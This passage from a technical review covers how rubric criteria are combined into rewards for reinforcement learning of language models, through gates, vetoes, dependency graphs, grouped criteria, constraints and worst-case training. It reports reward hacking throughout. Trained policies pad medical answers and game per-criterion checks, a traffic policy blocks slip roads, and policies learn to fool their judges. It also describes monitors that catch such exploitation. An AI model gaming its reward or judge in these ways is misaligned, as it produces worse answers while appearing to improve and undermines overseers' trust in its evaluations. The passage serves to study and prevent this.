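A gate builds the precondition into the formula. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train a model that answers questions about images. They divide the criteria into essential and additional ones and set the reward to

$$R=m\sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion *k*, from 0 to 1, and $m$ is normally 1. It drops to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. The rule therefore tolerates one essential criterion that the answer only partly meets. In the bicarbonate example, this gate would cut the reward of the answer without a dose from 0.81 to 0 and leave the short answer at 0.38, which reverses their order.

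How strict this gate is depends on the other answers in the group. Yu and colleagues first stretch the scores on each criterion, because an answer with one copying error and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. If every answer in the group is above a set threshold, the stretched scores run from 0.5 to 1. For example, scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 on an essential criterion become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the three answers get the same scores on a second essential criterion, the first two each have two partial scores, so both get a reward of 0 despite original scores of at least 0.91 on both criteria.

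On three training sets, the full method beat training on verified final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. The method also changes how the judge checks each criterion, so these figures don't isolate the gate's contribution.

A veto works like a gate but covers things an answer must not do. *CARE* (2026) adds constraints meant to block tricks that earn reward without improving the answer. It multiplies the rubric score by the pass-or-fail verdict on each constraint, so a single violation makes the whole reward 0. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on questions about images, cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rubric when the judge confirms a serious mistake. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, gives a penalty score to only one group of criteria when the agent violates a strict criterion, so the agent can still make up for it with good scores in other groups.

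According to *CARE*, earlier methods, including one from 2025 that uses rubrics as "anchors" for the reward, have effective vetoes. Independent evidence on that method is mixed. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, training a model with rubric anchors improved its results on open-ended tasks, especially on the Arena-Hard benchmark, but lowered them on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows precise instructions. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether the veto contributed to either change.

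### Dependency graphs

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* uses a softer rule called GEAR. False credit is reward or penalty from a criterion whose precondition doesn't hold, such as credit for using evidence when the facts are wrong. Before training, GEAR builds a graph for each rubric, with arrows from preconditions to the criteria that depend on them. Each arrow has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of the dependent criterion's credit that remains if the precondition fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for an activation condition, which determines whether the dependent criterion applies.

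The judge scores each criterion separately, and GEAR treats the score $p_i$ as the probability that the answer meets criterion *i*. It then works through the graph from the preconditions onwards:

$$q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\big[q_j+(1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big]$$

where the product covers the preconditions *j* of criterion *i*. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with $q_i$ in place of $p_i$. Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for using evidence but only 0.3 for factual accuracy. If accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the evidence score falls to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. If it is a weak one, the score falls only to 0.65.

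Activation conditions also prevent unfair penalties. For example, an answer should lose points for omitting a medical caveat only if it gives medical advice. If the probability that it gives advice is 0.05 and the probability that the caveat is missing is 0.95, the penalty has about 0.05 of its full weight.

A team could use activation conditions to represent the reader who dislikes fluent mistakes, which none of the rules in the previous section could do. It would list clarity twice, so that a clear answer gains 1 point if it is accurate and loses 1 point if it is inaccurate.

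The table gives average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks after training with each rule, over three runs.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating, which removes all credit from a criterion when its precondition fails, did worse than ignoring the dependencies between criteria. GEAR's developers consider hard gates brittle when the judge's scores are noisy. GEAR removed 96.5% of the false credit that the weighted sum gave, and kept more of the legitimate credit than hard gating did.

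### Groups that count only if every member holds

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how training on a weighted sum changes a policy. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, most of which had about 20 to 30 criteria each. They then used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to grade answers on HealthBench with two sets of criteria. The first score, coverage, uses criteria written for each conversation, the kind of rubric used in training. The second uses criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

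Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy gave a 10,890-character reply that failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

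The researchers could see the incentive for this before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed on a 0 to 100 scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation subtracted only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed its reward by about 1 point. A policy could therefore increase its reward by dropping its main advice and mentioning one more medical term.

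Their alternative, ProRubric, has a language model divide each rubric into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it complies with every criterion in the group:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group *k*, and $W_k$ is their total weight. The language model also rewrites each group as one description, ending with a failure clause that names something that would void the group, such as delaying urgent care. In practice, the judge reads this description and gives one verdict for the group.

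Grouping criteria changes which improvements are worth making. With six equally weighted criteria, meeting any one adds one unit to a summed reward. If they are grouped, so that the six units are given only when all six are met, meeting one adds an average of six units times the chance that the other five are met. That is 0.19 units if each of the others independently has a 50% chance of being met, and 3.5 units if each has a 90% chance. Adding an isolated fact therefore raises the reward little, while supplying the last missing part of a nearly complete group raises it a lot.

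The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs for each reward. "Grouped, original wording" uses ProRubric's groups without rewriting the criteria or adding failure clauses.

| Reward | Coverage | Physicians' criteria | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
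| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost on the physicians' criteria, or about a third. Using one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%, as did ProRubric. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with 29.5 for the weighted sum, 45.8 for ProRubric and 47.6 for one overall score.

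ProRubric with partial credit did about as well as the strict version, and the researchers don't claim that the strict version is better. All-or-nothing groups may therefore not be what matters. In all the successful rewards, the judge no longer scores each criterion alone. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single score for the whole list worked best.

No version returned to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up credit across groups, so the policy can earn more reward by adding material. Its answers are more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

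### Other explanations for the fall

Answer length can't be the whole explanation for the low score on the physicians' criteria. Halving the limit on response length made the answers 42% shorter but only raised that score from 26.0 to 27.1, and ProRubric's answers scored almost ten points higher despite being longer than the shortened ones. But the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the length of the untrained model's, so this control doesn't show how answers of that original length would score.

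Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model gives some evidence on that. With a strong penalty, the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote answers of 4,100 characters and scored 49.3 on the physicians' criteria, but its coverage rose only to 28.4. With a penalty a quarter as strong, it scored 27.9 on the physicians' criteria, while the policy trained with ProRubric scored 48.0, with coverage of 30.5 and answers of 4,900 characters. The ProRubric result is arguably the best compromise among the GRPO runs, and it suggests that ProRubric and the penalty work better together than either does alone.

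Changing the weights didn't help. When the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, the score was 25.3.

Adding one missing criterion, whether the response answered the question, stayed within its scope and suited the user, raised the weighted sum's score from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. It also raised ProRubric's score to 43.1. Some improvement was to be expected, since the added criterion resembles the physicians' criteria. Still, the result weakens the paper's claim that the medical criteria "are not to blame", because a policy is more likely to add irrelevant material when the rubric never penalises it.

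The results also depend on the judge, since no physician read the trained policies' answers. On a separate set of answers that physicians had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an average agreement score of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria for complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, the score on the physicians' criteria fell much less, from 78.0 to 69.8. With a third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, it fell from 33.7 to 14.4. The weighted sum therefore made the answers worse on these criteria according to all three judges, but the size of the fall varied.

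When two judges compared medical answers without seeing any rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to ProRubric in 33% of the decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. It is therefore unclear whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model, although it clearly did better than the weighted sum on the physicians' criteria.

### Other domains

The researchers also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored their answers on four general criteria: dealing with the main request first, adapting to the user, leaving out unhelpful or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change from the untrained model, in points out of 100.

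| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medical rubrics are especially easy to exploit because many criteria only require an answer to mention something. A scientific criterion might require a derivation. In science, naming a checklist item without discussing it left the reward unchanged for 195 of 300 edited answers. Grouping the original scientific criteria also helped little, so the rewritten descriptions seem to matter in that field. The researchers can't explain why writing improved under the weighted sum.

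Whether the scientific answers got worse depends on what people want from them. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole answers without a rubric, it picked those of the policy trained on the weighted sum over the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs, although it had scored that policy lower on the four general criteria. The policy's answers were longer and more complete, but less focused. The weighted sum also beat ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1, on ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature.

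### Different rules on the same verdicts

In October 2026, *From Structure to Validity* reported that the choice of rule for combining criteria made little difference to rubric evaluation. The researchers took each judge's verdicts on 1,500 cases with expert-written criteria and changed only how they weighted and combined those verdicts. The flat rule weights each criterion by an importance score from 1 to 5. The tree rule combines the verdicts through a hierarchy of related criteria. The researchers also tried both rules with Shen and colleagues' whitened uniform weights, which discount correlated criteria. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each rule picked the right answer, for two judges.

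| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 73.20 | 73.00 |
| Flat, whitened weights | 72.20 | 73.27 |
| Tree | 72.60 | 71.33 |
| Tree, whitened weights | 72.53 | 71.33 |

The only improvement on the flat rule is 0.27 points, or about four pairs in 1,500.

This result may differ from ProRubric's partly because the answers were fixed. A weighted sum and a gate disagree only when an answer misses something essential but has more points than its rival. Such answers may be rare in an evaluation set, but a policy trained on the sum learns to produce them. ProRubric also fine-tuned a model to imitate responses that a rubric had picked as the best of six. That model scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, above the untrained model, so choosing among existing answers with a rubric did no comparable harm. However, the imitated responses may have been better to begin with.

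The two studies also changed different things. The October study varied weights and hierarchy but didn't make any criterion a precondition for another. Changing the weights didn't help in either study.

The studies also differ in how the judge reaches its verdicts. The October study combined the same separate verdicts in different ways, whereas ProRubric's judge reads a whole group of criteria before giving a verdict. This judge may notice that the emergency referral is hard to find, which separate checks for each fact would miss. Part of ProRubric's gain may therefore come from better judging rather than from a better formula. The poor results for hard gating in the GEAR experiments fit this explanation, because that rule used separate scores, but those experiments also used different models and prompts. To test this, researchers could train one policy on the product of the separate verdicts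 in each group and another on a single verdict for the group.

### What strict rules cost

A rule that rewards an answer only if it meets every criterion can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, because every answer to a prompt may get the same reward. If an answer has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 30 criteria, it meets all of them only 4% of the time, and about 71% of groups of eight answers contain no success. When the ProRubric researchers merged all the criteria into one group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled answer groups, and coverage was lower than with several groups of criteria. A strict rule also gives a near miss and a dangerous answer the same reward of 0, so the policy gets no credit for moving from the dangerous answer to the near miss. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, defend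 weighted criteria because they give partial credit.

A strict rule also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of ten essential criteria, and its errors are independent, the rule will wrongly give about 40% of perfect answers a reward of 0. With an equally weighted average, the same errors would lower a perfect answer's reward by only 5% on average.

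Real judges can be much less reliable than that. In another test in *From Structure to Validity*, the researchers edited correct answers so that each violated one criterion, then asked two judges to identify exactly which one. They succeeded in 27% and 34% of cases. The researchers also had the judges first pick suspicious branches of the hierarchy, then check only the criteria inside them. For answers with faults in several branches, this lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 23.9% to 16.4%, because missing a branch at the first step meant missing every fault in it.

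The extra criterion in the ProRubric study improved the policy as one item in a weighted sum, but it would have been a particularly bad choice for a veto. The training judge marked 54% of the untrained model's answers as failing it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about half of a sample of those verdicts as unjustified. A veto would therefore have wrongly given more than a quarter of the answers a reward of 0.

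Finally, someone has to know which criteria depend on which. ProRubric's automatic checks confirm that each criterion belongs to exactly one group, but not that the grouping makes medical sense. One of its rubrics is for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The emergency group fails if the answer leaves out advice not to eat or drink, even if it tells the user to go straight to hospital. Another group is worth 118 of the rubric's 233 points and fails if the answer doesn't explain how pain in one part of the body can come from another. Most physicians probably wouldn't consider either omission so serious.

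Testing criteria together can show whether one is a precondition for the others. For the bicarbonate prompt, a team could ask physicians to choose between a thorough answer without the dose and a short answer that gives it. If most choose the short one, the weighted sum ranks the two incorrectly. For a gate to be justified, physicians should keep choosing the short answer no matter how much other useful material the team adds to the thorough one. Since most rubrics apply to only one prompt, the team would have to test types of criteria, such as doses or emergency referrals, and assume that the results hold for other prompts.

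## What training does to a calibrated combination

A joint test can show that a combined reward matches human judgments of the tested outputs. Training then changes the policy's outputs, and the criteria may correlate differently on the new ones. A wrong weight that hardly mattered in the test can then determine which outputs earn the most reward.

Suppose one team weights standardised accuracy and clarity scores at 0.8 and 0.2, and another weights them at 0.2 and 0.8. If the two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the rewards with weights $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(b_1,b_2)$ have a correlation of

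$$\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\rho\,(a_1b_2+a_2b_1)}{\sqrt{(a_1^2+a_2^2+2\rho a_1a_2)(b_1^2+b_2^2+2\rho b_1b_2)}}$$

For these two weightings, the formula simplifies to $(0.32+0.68\rho)/(0.68+0.32\rho)$. The last column of the table assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Correlation between accuracy and clarity | Correlation between the two rewards | Random pairs that the rewards rank differently |
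|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 34% |
| −0.5 | −0.04 | 51% |

If people's priorities match one weighting and the team trains on the other, the reward will still perform very well in a test on outputs where the criteria correlate at 0.9. Once the correlation has fallen to −0.5, it ranks pairs no better than chance.

Training can easily cause such a fall in correlation, because outputs that fail on every criterion become rarer. In the skewed batch of invented answers described earlier, accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.8. Removing the answers that are neither accurate nor clear lowers the correlation to −0.1, because most of the remaining differences are trade-offs. Training can also raise a correlation, as it did between running and passing tests in *CorrGRPO*.

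An interaction that the team left out can also start to matter during training. For the reader who dislikes fluent mistakes, the simple sum does worse as clear but wrong answers become more common, and a policy that learns to write clearly before it learns to be accurate will produce more of them.

### Proxy points

Researchers first studied the effect of too much training using single rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When policies were trained against a smaller model past a certain point, their scores from that model kept rising while their scores from the gold model fell.

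Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended this work to composite rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which first appeared in October 2023. As far as they knew, no one had done so before. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations, using two rewards. The first, METEOR, measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote, allowing for synonyms. The second is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. Instead of human ratings, they used the average of six automatic measures, three of overlap with the human line and three of diversity.

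They first trained policies on one reward at a time. Each time, the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they call the reward level at the peak the proxy point. They then plotted the evaluation score against both rewards, fitted a curved surface to the data from all these runs, and took its highest point as the joint proxy point. The joint point differed from the pair of proxy points found separately.

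Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards. Correlation can have this effect even when the rewards don't interact. Suppose two rewards, $x$ and $y$, start at 0, and the true worth of an output is $2x-x^2+2y-y^2$, which is highest when both rewards are 1. The table shows where worth peaks when a team trains on $x$ alone.

| What happens to $y$ as $x$ rises | Worth peaks at |
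|---|---|
| It stays at 0 | $x=1$ |
| It rises half as fast | $x=1.2$ |
| It falls half as fast | $x=0.4$ |

Calibrating each criterion separately finds the right limit only if $y$ stays fixed. An interaction between the criteria could also make the joint point differ from the points found separately. The researchers never varied the correlation directly, so their experiment can't show whether the correlation or an interaction caused the difference.

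### Constraints instead of fixed weights

With fixed weights, the policy keeps gaining from any reward it can still raise, even past that reward's proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore replaced the weighted sum with constraints. The policy stays as close as it can to the starting model $\pi_0$ while the average of each reward, $\bar r_i$, reaches a threshold $\theta_i$ set at its proxy point:

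$$\max_\pi\min_\mu\;\Big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\sum_i\mu_i(\bar r_i-\theta_i)\Big]$$

Here KL measures the distance between the policy and the starting model. Each $\mu_i$ acts as a weight that the algorithm raises during training while reward *i* is below its threshold and lowers when the reward is above it. In the version that did best, the weight can become negative, which pushes an excessive reward back down.

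This version and one that only required each reward to reach its threshold both achieved higher evaluation scores than the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. The constrained policy's performance was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% too low or too high gave worse results, as did thresholds from the separate proxy points. To avoid many preliminary runs, the researchers also used periodic evaluations to search for thresholds within one run of double length.

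That last comparison is direct evidence for joint calibration, but it covers only one dataset, one old model and two rewards. The researchers chose an evaluation score that both rewards would eventually lower, not one that resembles human judgement. They used that same score to set the thresholds and to compare the methods. The constraints also apply to averages, so a policy could meet them by mixing very good and very bad outputs.

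Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan object in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that constraints only move the problem from designing a reward to designing constraints. Measuring the thresholds partly answers this objection, but it requires some access to the true objective during training, a weakness Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge.

Later work has developed the algorithm more than the measurement of thresholds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the constrained method as a baseline, with a single learned reward model and the most cautious of several estimated proxy points. The original method's theory covers the average of the policies during training, not the final policy that a team would use. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap for objectives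 with minimum thresholds, but the designer still has to supply them.

Other methods change the weights without thresholds. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives more weight to objectives with more influence on the policy's updates. *SAW* (2026) moves weight towards criteria that the policy is still learning. In its tool-calling experiment, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward then rose sooner than under ordinary GRPO. Both methods base the weights on training progress, not on new human judgements. They may speed up learning, but they can also move the reward away from the exchange rate people intended.

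### Rewards that correlate with the true objective

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking explains why a good joint test isn't enough. They call a reward an *r*-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A joint test on existing outputs can estimate *r*, but under this definition the two rewards can differ by any amount on outputs the reference policy never produces.

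In one simulation, a few self-driving cars tried to improve traffic on a motorway. The true reward was shorter journeys, and the proxy was average speed. The two correlated when the cars drove roughly as people do. But a policy trained on speed learned to block the slip roads, which let the motorway traffic move freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a lower limit on the true gain from training:

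$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

Here $g$ is the gain in proxy reward, and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. $\chi^2$ is 1 less than the average, over the new policy's outputs, of each output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The formula applies only if the reference policy can produce every output that the new policy can.

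Suppose *r* is 0.96, the correlation between the two weightings when the criteria correlate at 0.9, and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the true reward rises by at least 0.96 − 0.28 × 2 = 0.40. If $\chi^2$ is 17, the lower bound is 0.96 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.16, so the policy may have become worse. The proxy agrees equally well with the true objective on the old outputs in both cases.

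This is a reason to penalise distance from the reference policy. Chatbot training usually uses the KL penalty, which grows with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If an output goes from 10 to 100 times as likely, the logarithm doubles, while the ratio itself, which $\chi^2$ uses, grows tenfold. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty based on $\chi^2$. For tasks with many steps, they apply it to the situations the policy reaches as well as to its individual actions, because slightly lower insulin doses at each step can add up to dangerous blood glucose levels.

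The table shows the true reward in four of their five environments, with the penalty type and strength that worked best in each.

| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on proxy, no penalty | Trained on proxy, best $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
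| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about a sixth of the possible improvement. The proxy in that simulation leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and staying close to the reference policy can't restore a missing criterion. The researchers also used the true reward to pick the best penalty, which a team couldn't do in practice. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and the ordinary KL penalty did almost as well, at 16.81.

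### Training for the worst case

Liu and colleagues (not the *GDPO* team) train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy. In practice, they maximise the lower limit above. They also have a version for several criteria, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights.

Suppose a team's joint tests can't distinguish weights of (0.8, 0.2) on accuracy and clarity from weights of (0.2, 0.8). One policy raises accuracy by 2 standard deviations and lowers clarity by 1, so it gains 1.4 under the first weighting and loses 0.4 under the second. Another raises both criteria by 0.6 and gains 0.6 under either weighting. Worst-case training favours the second policy because it is an improvement whichever weighting is right.

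Both versions had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true reward. To test a wider range of objectives, the researchers sampled 1,000 sets of weights at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The general version had a higher average reward than the earlier method and varied less across most correlations. The version for weighted sums lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training, while the general version hardly changed.

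The main practical difficulty is choosing *r*. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose. A team with joint tests could estimate *r* from human ratings of the reference policy's outputs, although noise in the ratings would make the estimate too low. The version for weighted sums also whitens the features and forbids negative weights on the whitened ones, but an original feature can still end up with a negative weight, like the reversed format reward described earlier. The researchers didn't test this version on language models, because their chatbot proxy was a single score.

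### Image metrics as training objectives

Image researchers have found a similar gap between judging outputs and training on the judgements. In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built six metrics that compare an image with a reference, each using a different neural network. They tested how well each metric's scores agreed with known image quality, then used each metric to train a model that enlarges small images. The metric whose network had random weights came last in every assessment test.

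The table gives the quality of the enlarged images, averaged over four other automatic metrics. In the last column, training also uses a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

| Network in the metric | Metric alone | Metric and discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, random weights | 57.99 | 55.71 |
| VGG-16 | 59.37 | 61.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.37 | 62.12 |
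| ConvNeXt | 56.53 | 61.64 |
| CLIP-ViT | 42.04 | 61.99 |
| Swin-T | 57.85 | 61.87 |

Without the discriminator, the random metric beat four of the five better assessors, two of them by a wide margin. With it, the five trained metrics gave nearly identical results, possibly because the discriminator keeps learning from the model's current outputs and can penalise new faults as they appear. But it didn't help the random metric, so updating a training signal as the model changes doesn't make up for a poor metric. No people rated the images, and the four metrics used as judges could also miss some faults.

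*HoOPOE* (2026), on computer-generated holograms, reports that optimising images for a detailed model of human vision produced pictures with high predicted quality that still looked degraded. The gap isn't inevitable, though. *MILO* (2025) presents its metric as both an accurate measure of quality and a useful training objective. For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions the usual practice of judging a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of preferences, since this accuracy may not predict how good the trained policy will be.

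### Recalibrating during training

A team can respond by pausing training, collecting new judgements on current outputs and updating the reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated updates with a gold reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust option, though it limited how far the policy could improve.

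New judgements for a combined reward should include overall judgements, because scores on separate criteria can't show whether the weights are still right. Judging a random sample of current outputs shows how often the reward is wrong, but pairs that plausible weightings rank differently are more useful for correcting it. Raters should also rejudge some earlier outputs, so that the team can tell a change in the policy from a change in the raters.

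If the criteria have become less correlated, each new judgement also provides more information about the weights than one collected before training. Late in training, however, the outputs may be so similar that part of this advantage disappears.

Monitoring correlations takes very little extra computation, because training already computes the criterion scores. With 500 outputs, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.88 to 0.92. A team can use the formula at the start of this section to check whether the weightings that fitted its original tests still agree. For the weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the correlation between the rewards falls below 0.9 when the correlation between the criteria falls below about 0.74, and the team could treat that as the signal to collect new judgements.

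The total reward can hide changes in the scores on individual criteria. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes a form of rubric hacking in which scores on the rubric's dimensions diverge while the total reward rises. Its method tracks and balances the dimensions, and a second method adds an overall preference reward. In tests on chat, science and medicine, the combination did better than a single reward or a simple sum of several.

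Monitoring the scores isn't enough if the policy has learned to fool the judge that produces them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy on held-out test prompts every 20 steps. The warning sign is a widening gap between their scores, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. The paper also tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a way to test such warning signs. They give a judge known biases so that they can identify when a policy starts to exploit those biases, and they are exploring an AI agent that finds this point from training logs.

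A better judge can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The policy had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria about whether something is present, but its factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality had declined.

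Held-out criteria can reveal such declines, as the physicians' criteria did in the ProRubric study. They have to cover qualities that the training rubric might miss, since a reworded copy of the rubric would have the same gaps. They are also no longer independent once the team uses them to choose weights or decide when to stop training, so the team needs another set for the final evaluation.

A basic check against human judgements can be inexpensive. Suppose the reward agreed with human choices on 75% of pairs before training. About 160 comparisons would then give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65% at the 5% significance level. At Lambert's price of around a dollar per judgement, ten such checks would cost about $1,600, though specialists would charge far more. Refitting the weights takes more judgements, especially with many criteria or interactions.

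The evidence that recalibration helps comes mostly from simulations in which another model or an automatic metric stands in for human raters. A gold model gives consistent answers, but real raters get tired, disagree and share biases that new ratings won't remove. The levelling off after three rounds suggests a few well-timed updates may bring most of the benefit. A team with a small budget could monitor correlations throughout and save some of its human judgements for when plausible weightings start to give different results. It should keep its old judgements when it refits the weights, because a reward fitted only to current outputs may again favour faults the policy has stopped producing.
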